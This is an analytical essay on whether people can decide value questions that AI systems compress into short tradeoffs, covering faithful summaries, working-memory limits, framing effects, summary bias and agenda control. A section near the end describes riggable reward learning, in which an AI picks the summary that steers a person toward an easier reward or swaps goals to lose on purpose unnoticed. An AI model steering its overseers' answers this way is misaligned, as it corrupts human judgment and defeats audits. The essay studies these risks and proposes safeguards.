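# Can people rule only on value questions that can be reduced to tradeoffs they can hold in mind?

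## What is the claim, and why might it be true?

In AI system design, deference means letting a person's judgment settle a question and acting on the answer. Designers can use it instead of fixing values in advance, and it appeals most where a system will meet situations nobody planned for. Suppose an AI system has to choose between two designs for a city's transit network. The designs differ in cost, reliability, the districts they reach and how long the streets will be dug up, and the system can estimate each of these better than any resident could. But it can't determine from these estimates whether faster journeys for the suburbs are worth slower ones in the old town. So it asks a resident which design is better and recommends the one she picks.

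She has received a value question, which is a question about what is better or what ought to be done that facts alone do not settle. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, gives a smaller example, in which one neighbor's right to play music conflicts with another's right to quiet. He expects that machines may one day apply the rules that people work out and "kick the hard cases back to us". This is the usual picture of deference, but it leaves open what happens when a hard case is too big for the person who gets it.

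If the resident cannot take in all the documents behind two transit designs, the AI system can make her task smaller in two ways. Compression replaces the full question with a shorter version that has few options and few considerations. For example, the system might ask whether she prefers design A, which costs less, or design B, which reaches more of the poorer districts. Factoring splits the question into small questions, has people answer them separately and then combines the answers. Compression aims at a human-scale tradeoff, a choice whose options and considerations one person can weigh together. The claim is that deference works only for value questions that can be reduced to such tradeoffs. On this view, a person may still answer other value questions, but her answer does not decide them.

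### The argument in steps

The following argument for the claim is a reconstruction. It combines premises from authors in administrative law, the philosophy of science and machine learning, who use them for their own purposes.

1. To defer a value question to a person is to let her judgment settle it.
2. Her judgment settles the question only if she grasps the options and what separates them.
3. She can weigh only a few things together.
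4. If she judges a shorter question in place of the full one, her verdict settles the full one only if the shortening kept its meaning.
5. So people can rule only on value questions that shrink to a human-scale tradeoff with their meaning intact.

Under Step 1, a system that predicts the resident's answer and acts on the prediction has not deferred to her, even if the prediction is right. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make this point with an election in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. Even if an AI system could forecast the result with certainty, announcing the forecast would not replace the vote, because the outcome gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and choose. They are writing about how a community sets its research priorities, and they allow it to delegate many routine choices, so the point applies more to a city's transit network than to the color of its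 bus shelters.

Heidari and Mohseni support step 2 by arguing that "what we do not understand we cannot contest or correct". A society that acts on answers it cannot follow may get good results, but they deny that it is governing itself. English law applies a similar standard to individuals. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision. The Act requires understanding but allows simplification to help achieve it, since a person does not count as unable to understand if she can understand an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one in simple language. The Act deals with people whose mind or brain is impaired, so it is only an analogy for a competent adult facing a difficult subject.

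People also don't need expertise to grasp a tradeoff. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) say in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what they need to understand, and for what purpose. In their example, a materials scientist and a community representative both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities, though neither could do the other's job. Likewise, the resident needs to know who will wait longer for a train and by how much, but not how to forecast ridership.

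The limit in step 3 has a long history in the study of organizations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) takes it from Herbert Simon's account of bounded rationality, which holds that officials cannot examine every course of action or keep in mind the entire systems they govern. The judges, legislators and citizens who oversee those officials have the same limits and less time. Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, argues that outsiders can judge the substance of a decision when the considerations are few, the causal chains short and the tradeoffs intuitive. A nineteenth-century court could decide whether a town had the authority to grant a license. Railroad rates, social insurance and the statistics of environmental risk became too complex for that kind of review, so courts turned to procedure and asked whether the agency had kept a record, given reasons and answered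 objections. "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during the US Supreme Court's deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution rules.

This history supports step 3 less firmly than it may seem to. The overseers in Caputo's account were short of time and training, as well as limited in how much they could hold in mind, and an institution (or a patient AI system) can supply time and training. The argument depends on a limit that remains after people have been trained.

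### A current proposal built on the same view

Caputo's proposal for what AI systems should do for government relies on the view behind the claim. He sorts administrative decisions into three types. Some apply settled criteria to many cases, as with disability benefits. Others, such as air quality standards, are technical rules based on long scientific records. The rest are value-laden tradeoffs on which reasonable people disagree even where scientists do not, such as emissions against economic production, drug safety against patients' access, and privacy against security. He would have AI systems help with all three types but not decide the value-laden tradeoffs. For those, they should make the tradeoff explicit, identify who wins and loses under each option, and present the choice "in terms that democratic institutions can evaluate". A system that resolved the tradeoff without people would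 risk "values laundering", in which an algorithm's apparent neutrality hides a choice about values.

Caputo gives the example of the recent revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble, all to change one number. Cost-benefit analyses of regulations also rest on assumptions that few legislators see. Caputo suggests that an AI system could tell a legislator that a rule's benefits exceed its costs only if we assume a particular value for a statistical life, discount rate for future harms and baseline, and then show how the conclusion changes when those assumptions change. The legislator could then argue about three assumptions instead of working through a very long record.

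The proposal does not settle whether someone who has ruled on the three assumptions has ruled on the regulation. Caputo recognizes that an agency could slant an explanation it controls, so he would require it to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, and would have an independent body check samples for balance. He also asks whether a tool that helps citizens write structured comments would force their concerns into approved categories, and he would still let anyone submit unstructured comments. These safeguards test whether a summary treats each side fairly, but a summary could pass and still lead the legislator to a verdict that she would drop if she understood the whole record.

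### When is a compression faithful?

A faithful compression is one on which the person gives the verdict that she would give on the full question if she had the time and help to understand it. Let q be the full question and s(q) the version that she sees. Let J be the verdict she gives, and J* the verdict she would give with full understanding. Then s is faithful when

J(s(q)) = J*(q).

In the transit case, the resident reads that design A costs a fifth less and that design B reaches two more districts, and she picks A. With a month to study the plans and a planner to question, she would have found that A is cheaper because it ends the night service that hospital cleaners depend on, and she would have picked B. So J(s(q)) is A, J*(q) is B, and the compression fails even though every statement in it was true. Adding a line about the night service might have fixed it. For a neighbor who cares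 only about the tax bill, the original two lines were faithful. J and J* are both specific to a person, so a summary that is faithful for one resident can mislead another.

The equation compares only verdicts, so a summary can easily pass by luck. If the resident sees only the letters A and B and chooses at random, she will match her own considered verdict half the time. The standard should therefore apply to a method of shortening rather than to a single summary, and the equality should hold across many questions, including ones where the facts differ. If design B had been the one to end the night service, the same method should have produced a summary that included that fact. Zhu and colleagues come close to stating this requirement when they write that a useful simplification "must preserve the relationships relevant to its intended use".

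A harder problem is that nobody observes J*. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) raises this problem for attempts to infer from behavior what people would prefer if their cognitive limits were relaxed. All the data come from people who have those limits, so researchers have no ground truth for choosing between models of the unlimited person. They can approach J* by giving someone more time and better help and seeing whether her verdict changes, but they cannot reach it that way. If a system already had J*(q), asking people would add no information about it. Heidari and Mohseni hold that the system should ask anyway, partly because the answer carries authority and partly because people provide a check that does not depend on the system under scrutiny.

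J* may also not be a single verdict. Zhu and colleagues observe that understanding the alternatives helps people form preferences as well as express them. If the resident forms her view of night buses during her month of study, a different month with a different planner might have led her to a different view. The test is clearest for questions on which any fair course of study would lead her to the same view.

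### Large questions and questions outside a person's concepts

The transit question is hard for the resident because it has too many parts to weigh at once, though she could understand each one given an afternoon and a decent explanation. A question that is hard for this reason is a large question. Christiano and colleagues call a task "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform it nor take it in well enough to judge someone else's performance, and designing a transit system is one of their examples. J*(q) exists for a large question, meaning that the resident has a considered verdict to reach. The difficulty is finding a summary or some other procedure that gets her to it.

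Other questions depend on ideas that the person lacks and may be unable to acquire. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer expects a superintelligent AI to have options that human concepts would fit awkwardly at best. He doubts that it is meaningful to ask what a creature would want regarding possibilities it cannot comprehend, because it would have to be a different creature to comprehend them. If he is right, J*(q) does not exist for a question that the person cannot comprehend. The right-hand side of the equation is then undefined, so no summary can be faithful, however honest or skillful.

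A question doesn't belong in this class just because someone lacks a concept it uses. A resident who has never heard of a discount rate can learn what one is in a morning, so a question that depends on discount rates is merely large for her. Conitzer contrasts his scenario with a milder one, in which AI systems surpass people but people could still, "with a lot of effort and help", usefully weigh in on decisions. People may not be able to tell which of the two they are in, because someone who fails to follow an explanation does not know whether a better one exists.

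In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that when people cannot answer for an AI system, it will have to extend human concepts to new situations itself, and should do so using the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. The system then does the reasoning instead of the person, but the standard is still much like J*, so Conitzer's doubt also applies wherever no amount of human reflection would reach a verdict.

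### Where the argument can be attacked

Critics can dispute whether people need to grasp a question to rule on it. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and still prescribe lithium without one. But a patient who doesn't know how a drug works can still weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, which is what step 2 is about. A stronger objection concerns groups. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a scientific community can understand something that no single member fully grasps, provided that its members understand the parts between them and the community can check and contest the result. If that also holds for value questions, a city council could rule on a transit network that no councilor could weigh alone, and step 2 would require too much of the individual.

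People may also be able to get round the limit on what they can weigh. Factoring, which splits a question into parts, rests on this hope. Christiano and colleagues would have copies of an AI system assess the considerations in the transit case one by one, and have a person combine the results. But they say that combining them "requires making value judgments", for instance about which risks are acceptable, so someone must still answer part of the value question. Factoring defeats the argument only if that part is small enough for a person to weigh, and if answers that people gave separately keep their meaning when someone combines them.

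A value question may also lose some of its meaning when it is shortened. Doubts about grasp or about the limit, if they succeed, show that people can rule on more than the claim allows. Doubts about faithful compression don't count against the claim, but if they succeed, fewer questions meet its condition. Suppose that every summary short enough for the resident leaves out something that would have changed her mind, or that whoever writes the summary can steer her to either design. The claim would then be true of the transit question, and she would be unable to rule on it.

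## How much can a person weigh at once, and what is lost when a question is cut to that size?

Step 3 of the argument is that a person can weigh only a few things at once. The most famous estimate is seven, from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Miller noticed that people can tell apart about six or seven categories when they judge stimuli one at a time, and that they can repeat about as many items right after hearing them. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he was cautious about whether the match was more than a coincidence.

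Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the experiments since Miller and arrived at a lower number, about four chunks on average. A chunk is a set of items that are strongly linked to one another in long-term memory and much more weakly linked to whatever else the person has in mind. The string "fbicbsibmirs" has twelve letters, but someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember. People in ordinary memory tests raise their scores by grouping items this way and rehearsing them, so Cowan relied on experiments that interfered with both, for example by showing a large array of items very briefly or having people keep repeating a single word while they saw a list. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes later experiments in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or familiar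 pairs.

Psychologists still disagree about what limits working memory. Under one theory described in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, people have about four slots and forget whatever doesn't fit. Under the rival theory, they can hold any number of items, but the items share a limited resource, so each becomes less precise as the list grows. Someone who hears eight facts about a transit plan will forget some of them if the first theory is right. If the second is right, she will remember all eight imprecisely and may believe that she has weighed them.

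People also lose track of which fact belongs to what. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports experiments in which participants memorized word lists of different lengths and then had to recall a specific word from the list. They made more errors on longer lists, but the wrong word was usually another from the same list and very rarely one that had not been on it. A resident with this problem would remember that one design ends the night service and one design costs a fifth less, but might attach both facts to the wrong design.

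### How many things can people relate to one another?

These experiments measure memory, but a resident choosing between two designs can keep the documents in front of her. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, ran an experiment closer to her situation. They gave 30 academics and graduate students a set of graphs and an incomplete sentence about them, and asked for the wording that made the sentence true. The participants had experience with this kind of data and did not have to remember it, since the graphs accompanied the sentences.

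The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is greater for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If y is how much people like each cake on average, the interaction between freshness and flavor is

(y[fresh carrot] − y[frozen carrot]) − (y[fresh chocolate] − y[frozen chocolate]).

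If this quantity is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact, and stating the interaction takes eight averages instead of four. Four variables take sixteen averages and five take thirty-two. A reader cannot consider the variables one at a time, because each one's effect depends on the others.

Participants were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The press release *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes one participant as saying "I kept losing information". The key comparisons kept the amount of text and the number of bars about equal, for instance by matching two three-way interactions with one four-way interaction, so extra reading alone is unlikely to explain why the harder problems were harder. Halford and his colleagues concluded that four variables are the limit.

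A study of thirty people doing one kind of task is weak evidence for a general law. The task also had right answers, and nobody had to decide what mattered. But the study is closer than the memory experiments to the evidence required for step 3, because the participants were trained and had the material in view but still failed.

### What do writing, time and grouping add?

Writing things down solves most of the memory problem. Cowan excludes experiments in which a display stays in view during recall, because people can look again and refill their memory. His limit of four chunks therefore applies to people working without notes. A table with one column for each transit design would also prevent the mistake Oberauer studied, since it would keep the night service with the right design. With it, the resident can go through twenty considerations if she can judge each one separately.

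When people study new material for longer, they link its parts, and several chunks become one. A planner who has worked on transit for years hears "hub and spoke" and thinks of a whole arrangement of lines, transfers and typical complaints, while a resident has to assemble it from pieces. After a month of study, the resident would have some of these larger chunks too.

The press release on Halford's experiment gives the example of a baker who groups creaming the butter, sugar and egg into one step. The resident could likewise group walking distance, waiting time and transfers as "convenience". This works as long as she doesn't need to consider those factors separately. If a long walk to the stop bothers her only at night, and only one design runs at night, she needs to know how far she would walk under that design, which an overall convenience rating doesn't show.

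None of these aids removes the limit that Halford and his colleagues measured. Their participants could see the graphs and had years of practice, and the problems were designed so that they couldn't be broken into smaller ones. Step 3 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Given paper, time and help, people can work through long lists of considerations, but they have trouble once four or more considerations change one another's importance. The experiment doesn't show how many value questions are like that.

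A person who reaches the limit may not notice. In a University of Queensland (2005) announcement of the results, Halford warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves some aspects out, and so make the wrong decision. This also compresses the task, but nobody planned the compression or can inspect it. Even if the AI system gives the resident the complete file, she may judge a shorter version that she made in a hurry. The losses below can occur whether she or the AI system shortens the file.

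### Options and considerations that drop out

Suppose the city could also put its buses in separate lanes for a third of the cost of either transit design, and the resident would prefer this option. If the AI system asks her to choose between A and B, she can't give her preferred answer, however much detail it provides about those two. In the notation of the previous section, J(s(q)) can only be A or B, so the compression fails whenever J*(q) is anything else.

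*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening to a whole debate. Political pressure makes standardized test scores the focus of education policy, so voters and parents argue about how to raise scores and do not consider the aim of bringing up creative or well-rounded citizens. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not measure it, but it shows that an option can be lost without anyone rejecting it, because the question was framed in terms that excluded it.

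The harm from omitting a consideration is harder to notice, because the option the resident would have wanted is still available to her. The night service in the previous section was an example. A consideration matters to the choice only if the options differ on it. If both designs would close the same street for a year, a summary can leave out the closure without affecting which one she picks. But if she can also reject both designs, the summary needs to include the closure.

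### Numbers that don't register

A summary can include a consideration but leave out how large it is. "Design A costs less" is true whether the saving is one percent or fifty. Giving the figure may not solve this, because people often respond to the kind of thing at stake and hardly at all to how much of it there is, a tendency psychologists call scope neglect.

The standard example comes from William Desvousges and his colleagues, who asked people in the early 1990s what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, the three groups offered about the same amount.

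Each respondent saw only one of the three numbers. Someone who reads that 20,000 birds will die has no easy way to tell whether that is a lot, and may answer by thinking of a single bird covered in oil. If so, the number played no part in the judgment. Other respondents may have wanted to show that they cared about the problem, and would have offered the same amount for any number of birds even after thinking about it. Their answers would accurately reflect their views. The original comparison shows only that the number had little effect on the answers. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would have to show people all three figures and ask whether they would still offer the same amount for each.

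An AI system that asks someone a value question should therefore give her something to compare a quantity with. She can weigh "Forty thousand passengers would lose their night service" more easily if she also knows the total number of night passengers, or what happened when another line closed.

### Accurate descriptions that lead to different verdicts

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of how wording affects choices. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 and to choose between two programs. In one version, the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. In the other version, 400 people would die for certain under the first program, while the second had a one-in-three chance that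 nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Most people chose the second. Both versions accurately described the same outcomes.

This kind of result can reveal unfaithful compression, even though nobody can observe a person's fully informed verdict, J*. Let s₁ and s₂ be two accurate summaries of the same question, q. If J(s₁(q)) differs from J(s₂(q)), they can't both equal J*(q), so at least one summary is unfaithful for that person. The same reasoning applies to randomly formed groups. Suppose 70 percent of people choose the safe program under one wording and 40 percent under the other. Then at least 30 percent would switch if they saw the other wording, and each of them would reach a verdict that differs from J* under at least one wording. At least one of the two wordings is therefore unfaithful for at least 15 percent of people. The method doesn't show which wording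 that is, and two summaries that produce the same verdict may both be unfaithful.

Perhaps people would switch less if they knew more about the options. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers*, looked into this with 198 students at Penn State. Each student faced four choices between a safe option and a gamble, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Before choosing, they could open up to four of seven information cards, on subjects such as cost, reliability and the worst case. The students chose the safe option this often:

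| Cards opened | Options worded as gains | Options worded as losses | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 (8 to 30) |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 (−18 to 12) |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 (−6 to 17) |

Chandramouli and Gernand say that their design cannot show that the cards reduced framing in people. The students decided for themselves how many cards to open, so those who opened more may simply have been more careful or more interested. The outbreak and the fund always appeared as gains and came first, while the storm and the wildfire always appeared as losses and came last, when students were opening fewer cards. The gap in the first row could therefore come partly from the topics or from fatigue. The intervals in the other two rows are also wide enough to include a gap of more than ten points.

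Chandramouli and Gernand had more control over the six language models they tested, since they could set the number of cards and present every topic in both wordings. Without cards, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording was about losses. With cards, the gap shrank in 17 of 18 comparisons, but it fell reliably within ten points in only two. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have narrowed the gap partly by pushing the models toward the safe option. All six models answered without a reasoning step, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite other work in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of wording. Still, if an AI system both reads the file and writes the summary, the file's wording may affect the question the resident gets.

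Chandramouli and Gernand also notice that the two descriptions of the outbreak may not be exact complements. Readers of "200 people are saved" have to work out that 400 die, while the other wording mentions the deaths outright. Some of the apparent effect of tone may therefore come from this omission, and a summary could guard against it by giving both numbers.

### What happens when a language model writes the summary?

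Summaries by language models often change the tone of the original. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86 percent of cases on average, ranging from 14.5 to 34.5 percent depending on the model and the type of text.

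One of their examples is a long review of a tablet. The customer calls it fun, useful for the price, light and sometimes very fast, complains about its storage, battery and connection, and is sending it back. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the complaints and the return but reduced the praise to a clause about customization and apps. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. Nothing important in the summary was false, and a shopper might well have made the same decision from either text, but someone who wanted a cheap tablet for streaming might not have, since the customer also wrote in the original that it plays things well from the cloud.

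Most of the changes behind the 21.86 percent figure were to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative made up at most 2.2 percent of any model's summaries in either direction. GPT-4o-mini's labels were wrong about 8 percent of the time when the researchers checked them against customers' star ratings, so some of the changes may be labeling errors. The four models that wrote the summaries were small or already old (GPT-3.5-turbo, two Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini), and current systems may do better. Most importantly, Alessa and her colleagues measured texts and did not ask anyone to make a decision. They say that a study with users is still to come. They found that changes in tone are common in summaries by such models, but we can't tell from this how often a reader's verdict would change.

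The researchers tried 18 ways to fix these problems, and none fixed them all. When one model had to give equal space to the beginning, middle and end of each review, its summaries covered more of the text, but the share that leaned toward the beginning rose from 7 to 15 percent. When the same model was told to be unbiased and preserve the original sentiment, the rate of tone changes in the news interviews fell only from 21.9 to 21.0 percent.

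### When reasons become scores

Suppose the resident picks design B because hospital cleaners need a way home at night, and the AI system records only "B, 8 out of 10". If the hospital starts its own shuttle the following year, she may no longer prefer B. Someone would need to know her reason, and not just her score, to see that she should be asked again. This loss may be the most serious one for a system that will meet situations nobody planned for, because a score can be correct when she gives it and useless a year later.

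De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, shows the mechanism with someone called Miriam, who values a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu. He defines the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam counts a case of flu as −100 and no flu as 0, and believes a flu shot lowers her risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so the shot is worth 15 to her even though r(o) is zero. If she then learns she is immune, the same calculation gives zero, but a system that stored only the number 15 would go on recommending the shot. De Font-Reaulx objects that utility functions, which give every outcome a single number, can represent how much Miriam values the shot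 and how much she values avoiding flu, but not that she values the shot because it helps her avoid flu.

Edelman and colleagues apply the same complaint to public disagreements. One group ranks free speech above content moderation because it helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation first because harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. The two groups could argue about these reasons and might revise them, but if an institution records only the rankings, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues also describe how a value changes as it passes through organizations that each record it more crudely. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommendation system, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market.

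They propose instead "thick models of value", which record values in a structured form along with what supports them. They concede that this is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. Including the support would also make the record longer, and someone would have to shorten it again before another person could weigh it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a further danger, value capture. People start out with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers simplified versions, usually in numbers, and come to reason with those instead. For instance, a councilor might go into politics to make the old town a better place to live, see a monthly chart of average journey times, and after some years care mainly about the chart. The test of faithful compression can miss this. If the chart has changed what the councilor cares about, J and J* may agree, and the compression will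 pass because the test takes her values as given.

### Does a loss matter if the verdict stays the same?

An obvious objection is that every summary leaves things out, and the AI system asked the resident for a decision, not for a complete account of what she knows and feels. On this view, if she would choose B after a month of study and she chooses B after reading two lines, the summary has done no harm.

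Omitting considerations from the summary often makes no difference to a single decision. Let dᵢ be how strongly consideration i counts for design A in the resident's view, with negative values favoring design B. If the considerations simply add up, she prefers A when the sum of the dᵢ is positive. Let K be the total for the considerations the summary keeps and O the total for those it omits. The omissions change her verdict only if O has the opposite sign from K and is larger in magnitude. Suppose cost counts +3 and the additional districts count −2, so K is +1 and she picks A. Leaving out a consideration worth −0.5 doesn't change her choice, because the full total is still positive. Leaving out the night service, at −4, reverses it.

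Omissions are also hard to judge one at a time. Suppose that, in the same example, the summary leaves out six small matters worth −0.25 each. None alone would have changed her mind, so an editor who checked each one could honestly call it minor. Together they come to −1.5, enough that she should have picked B. Small omissions tend to cancel out if they favor different options. But things are often left out for the same reason, such as being hard to measure, and then they may well favor the same option. A summary of the transit plans that includes only what the city has figures for might leave out the noise, the lost shade and the closed corner shops, all of which count against the same design.

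The reply is therefore strong when one option is far ahead but weak when the choice is close, which is when a system has most reason to ask. The arithmetic also assumes that the weight of each consideration doesn't depend on the others. If that assumption is false, it may be wrong to call an omission small.

The reply that the verdict stays the same works for a decision that someone makes once and then carries out. But if the system will apply the verdict to later cases, as with the hospital shuttle, an unchanged verdict does not make up for the lost reasons.

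### Are human values simple enough to summarize?

How much a summary can omit depends partly on how many different things people care about. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that people care about a great many. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and argues that these don't reduce to one another. It adds that a small omission could lose all of the value. If a complete description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI system with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95 percent of it, for example because the missing bytes specified that someone must be conscious to enjoy it.

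Arbital's reason for expecting no short description of values is that most 1,000-byte strings can't be compressed much by any method. This is true of strings picked at random, but it is weak evidence about values. Most possible grids of colored dots can't be compressed much either, yet photographs can, because they have structure.

De Font-Reaulx claims that values have structure too. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. People make predictions like this all the time, even about strangers and about catastrophes that have never happened. De Font-Reaulx concludes that values are not irreducibly complex, since someone who knows the more basic ones can work out many of the rest.

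The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The scorpion example shows that people can derive many values from a smaller set, but that set may still be long, and Frankena's list consists of candidates for it. Arbital discusses an AI system that has to act well without consulting people again, whereas a resident who receives a summary can still be consulted. She brings all her values to the question, so the summary only needs to describe the options. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI system keeps proposing versions of a happy life, such as a brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and a person rejects each one as soon as she hears it. She can easily rule on these short questions even though she could not have written out her values in advance.

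Complexity makes the summary hard to write, because the writer has to know which facts about the options would matter to her, and that depends on her values. De Font-Reaulx's kind of inference would help, since a system with the information that she cares about low-paid night workers can infer that the night service belongs in the summary. It helps less with values that don't follow from the system's other information about her. If she would give up a good deal to keep a particular row of plane trees because her father planted them, a system without that information has no basis for including them.

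## Does whoever shortens the question end up deciding it?

Someone who writes a summary can steer the reader without including anything false. Suppose six considerations bear on a transit proposal. A resident gives the three in favor weights of +5, +3 and +2, and the three against weights of −4, −4 and −3. These add up to −1, so she would reject the proposal if she saw all six. But the summary has room for only three, and she takes those three to be the whole case.

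There are 20 ways to choose three of the six considerations for a summary. In ten of these summaries, most of the considerations favor the proposal, and she accepts it. Even the least favorable of the ten, with +3, +2 and −4, totals +1. In the other ten, most count against the proposal, and she rejects it. The most favorable of those, with +5, −4 and −3, totals −2. All 20 summaries are accurate, so whoever picks the three considerations can determine her verdict without telling her anything false. This differs from a framing effect, in which rewording the same facts changes the verdict, because here the writer changes which facts she gets.

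### Control of the agenda

A chair who decides which options come to a vote, and in what order, has a similar power over a group. In *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), Levine and Plott describe using this power on their flying club, which was about to vote on the size and makeup of its fleet. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. The members had strong, conflicting opinions and were to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed one to get the fleet they wanted.

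One meeting can't show how much the agenda mattered, since the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. The two then ran laboratory tests, and in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) they concluded that someone can control a group's decision through the agenda alone, "within a range of circumstances". They did not yet know the limits of that range or exactly what principles underlie the influence.

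Whoever splits a question into simpler votes can sometimes decide the result, even when every voter understands each vote and answers honestly. For example, three councilors are choosing between design A, design B and separate bus lanes. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers B, then the bus lanes, then A, and the third prefers the bus lanes, then A, then B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats the bus lanes, and the bus lanes beat A. If the chair starts with A against B and puts the winner against the bus lanes, the bus lanes win. If she starts with B against the bus lanes, A wins, and if she starts with A against the bus lanes, B wins.

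This method doesn't work on a single resident with a stable ranking, because her favorite wins whatever the order of the comparisons. But an AI system that asks a whole city's residents to make simple comparisons and combines their answers is in the same position as the chair.

### Systems that gain from the answer

Levine and Plott cared which aircraft the club bought. The way an AI system learns can give it a similar stake in a city's transit network. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines systems that learn their reward function, the rule that scores their results, while already trying to score well. If people's answers determine the rule, the system does better when those answers lead to a rule that is easy to score well on.

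Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the learner's own actions can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In their running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child scores 10 with a banker's reward function and 1 with a doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the best move is to ask the mother, so the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

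Two accurate summaries can work in the same way as the two parents. Suppose a system scores 10 for delivering design A if the resident chooses A, but only 1 for delivering design B if she chooses B, because A is easier to build. If it can predict that one summary will lead her to A and the other to B, it scores higher by sending her the first. The system would prefer A even if no designer gave it that preference, because her answer sets its target and it controls the question.

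Checking the overall balance of the answers may not catch this. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether a system plays chess as white or black, and the system is supposed to win with the color it gets. Before the flip, it can swap the goals so that it scores when its opponent wins. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Over many games, the goal is still a white win half the time and a black win half the time, but the system now tries to lose every game. An auditor who checked only that residents chose A and B equally often could miss a similar reversal.

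Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A learning process is uninfluenceable when the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the system's actions can reveal it but not change it. For example, if the two parents always agree, the child learns the same thing from either. In the resident's case, the system would have to aim at J*(q), the verdict she would give with full understanding, and treat her actual answer as evidence about it. A slanted summary would then give the system worse evidence without changing its target. But if J*(q) is not a single verdict, the system can still influence its own target.

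Designers can also remove some of the incentive by having one system write the summary and another carry out the decision. The summarizing system then gains nothing from either answer, though it may still leave out something important by mistake.

### Is there a neutral summary?

A city might instead try to bind the writer with a rule that favors neither side. This is what some plausible rules do with the six considerations:

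| Rule | Weights shown | Sum | The resident's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | varies | −0.5 on average | accepts half the time |
| The strongest on each side | +5, −4 | +1 | accepts |
| The two strongest on each side | +5, +3, −4, −4 | 0 | undecided |
| The three with the most weight | +5, −4, −4 | −3 | rejects |
| All six | +5, +3, +2, −4, −4, −3 | −1 | rejects |

Showing only the strongest consideration on each side leads to the wrong verdict here, because one large advantage makes up half of the case for the proposal, while the case against it consists of three drawbacks of similar size. This is so even though the method sounds fair and resembles Caputo's requirement that agencies present alternatives with the strongest arguments for them. Showing the three weightiest considerations leads to the right verdict, but it would fail with other weights. If she had two considerations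 at +4 each and three at −3 each, the total would be −1 and she should reject the proposal, but the top three would add up to +5.

The random rule favors neither side over many summaries, but the resident gets only one, which may favor either side by chance. To apply any of the other rules, the writer has to know how much each consideration matters to her, and even which side it belongs on. A quieter street is an advantage to someone who sleeps there but a drawback to someone who runs a café on it. So the only way to cut the list without relying on anyone's values is to do it at random.

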